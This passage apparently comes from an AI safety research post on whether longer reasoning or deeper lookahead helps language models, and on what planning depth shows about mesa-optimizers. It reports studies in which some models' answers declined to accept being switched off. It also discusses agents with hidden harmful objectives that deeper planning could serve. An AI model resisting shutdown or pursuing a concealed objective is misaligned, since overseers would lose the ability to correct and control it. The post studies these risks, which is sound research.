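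These results are consistent with the finding that longer reasoning can lower accuracy. The models could submit many answers, and McFadyen and colleagues counted the best one, so the scores could not fall. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores dropped on most tests, especially HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, found that the benefit of writing out steps also depends on how varied a task is and how many steps it takes. They trained some models to write a proof before judging whether a logical statement was true, and others to answer directly. They then tested both on statements that needed longer proofs than those in training. Writing a proof usually helped when the statements were varied and the proofs short. When the statements were similar and the proofs long,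 direct answers were better by up to 50 percentage points, partly because models writing long proofs often never finished. Writing out steps can therefore make a model worse even on a task that clearly consists of steps.

### How far does this resemble lookahead pathology?

In both cases, more computation can lead to worse decisions because the program or model handles unreliable intermediate results badly. But a model can write a longer text without searching deeper, for example by repeating itself, checking an earlier step or considering an irrelevant detail. It usually follows one line of reasoning, with no opponent and no minimax to multiply errors. The model could also return to its earlier answer, which stays in the text, whereas minimax discards the estimates of nearer positions.

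The comparison works better when a program searches over partial answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes this from lengthening a single line of reasoning. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a second model scores partial solutions and the program continues the most promising ones. With one sample, this method beat plain repeated sampling by more than 20% in one test, but with 32 samples it was about 5% worse.

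The guided search still improved with more samples, though more slowly, so this isn't strictly lookahead pathology. Agarwal and colleagues found something closer to it with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial answers and extends them. For some models, accuracy fell as the search kept more partial answers. But this made the search wider rather than deeper, so the result only partly matches lookahead pathology.

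### Competing forecasts

The best support for gradual deepening is OpenAI's finding that models get better at answering without written reasoning as their perplexity falls. Pachocki's proposal to measure progress by perplexity relies on a similarly steady relation. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* also predicts a regular pattern for longer tasks, in which doubling the cost at first lets a model complete a task twice as long, and then the returns level off. More capable models reach longer tasks before the returns level off.

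None of this measures lookahead inside a forward pass. A more direct test would compare copies of a network saved throughout training. The idea that lookahead deepens gradually would be in doubt if a future step had no effect in one copy and its full effect in the next, while perplexity fell smoothly.

Search may instead appear suddenly because, as Hubinger and colleagues argued, a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance. It did appear suddenly in the star-graph models. A network that gained a little from each part of a new step, even without easier cases in its training data, would be evidence against this forecast.

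Ivan Vendrov expects networks to keep relying on something closer to a bundle of heuristics, because comparing options uses computation that could improve a direct policy. One step of lookahead was enough in two thirds of Laidlaw and colleagues' environments, which seems to support this, although their program evaluated that step by playing many random games to the end, which is also a form of lookahead. Vendrov's forecast would be in doubt if larger networks compared more lines of play, and longer ones, than smaller networks do, and if further training could not restore their strength after researchers disabled the comparison.

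All three forecasts could be right for different tasks. Shallow lookahead is the safest forecast where feedback is frequent, and gradual growth is more likely where training mixes short and long problems. A sudden jump is most likely where only a complete search is rewarded, although the network may never learn to do one.

### Depth does not reveal the objective

Measuring how far ahead a network looks doesn't show that it searches internally, let alone that it is a mesa-optimizer. The network may follow a single sequence of actions a long way without comparing it with others.

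Steady gains from comparing more lines would make one assumption held by people who expect mesa-optimizers more plausible. Those who doubt it can point out that the known chess and language networks seem to compare few lines within a forward pass. But a language model can also write out several plans, evaluate them and choose one. That process would be a search even if each forward pass looked only a short way ahead.

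Hubinger and colleagues' maze example shows why an agent's objective can't be inferred from its planning depth. While every door is red, an agent that plans ten steps ahead to reach doors takes the same routes as one that plans ten steps ahead to reach red objects, and a probe finds the same future squares in both. Doubling their lookahead would make each agent better at reaching its target, but would not show which target it had. Depth still matters for safety, because looking further ahead could let an agent with a harmful objective find plans that achieve it only much later.

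Longer written reasoning doesn't reliably reveal an objective either. When Gema and colleagues asked models how they felt about being switched off, the share of answers that accepted it fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 as reasoning got longer, but rose from 72% to 76% for o3. The question was hypothetical, and the answers may not match what the models would do.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides models' errors into bias, where a model keeps making the same mistake, and variance, where its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Hägele and colleagues asked models the same questions at least 30 times and found that the longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of error that came from variance. They conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

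This gives some support to those who doubt mesa-optimizers, but a larger share of variance doesn't show whether consistent errors are becoming more or less frequent. If bias falls from 10 points of error to 2 while variance falls from 10 to 6, variance's share of the total rises from half to three quarters, even though the model has become more consistent in absolute terms. Giving models larger reasoning budgets also reduced the share of variance, so length itself may not be the cause. A model with a stable harmful objective could still make random mistakes on science questions unrelated to that objective.
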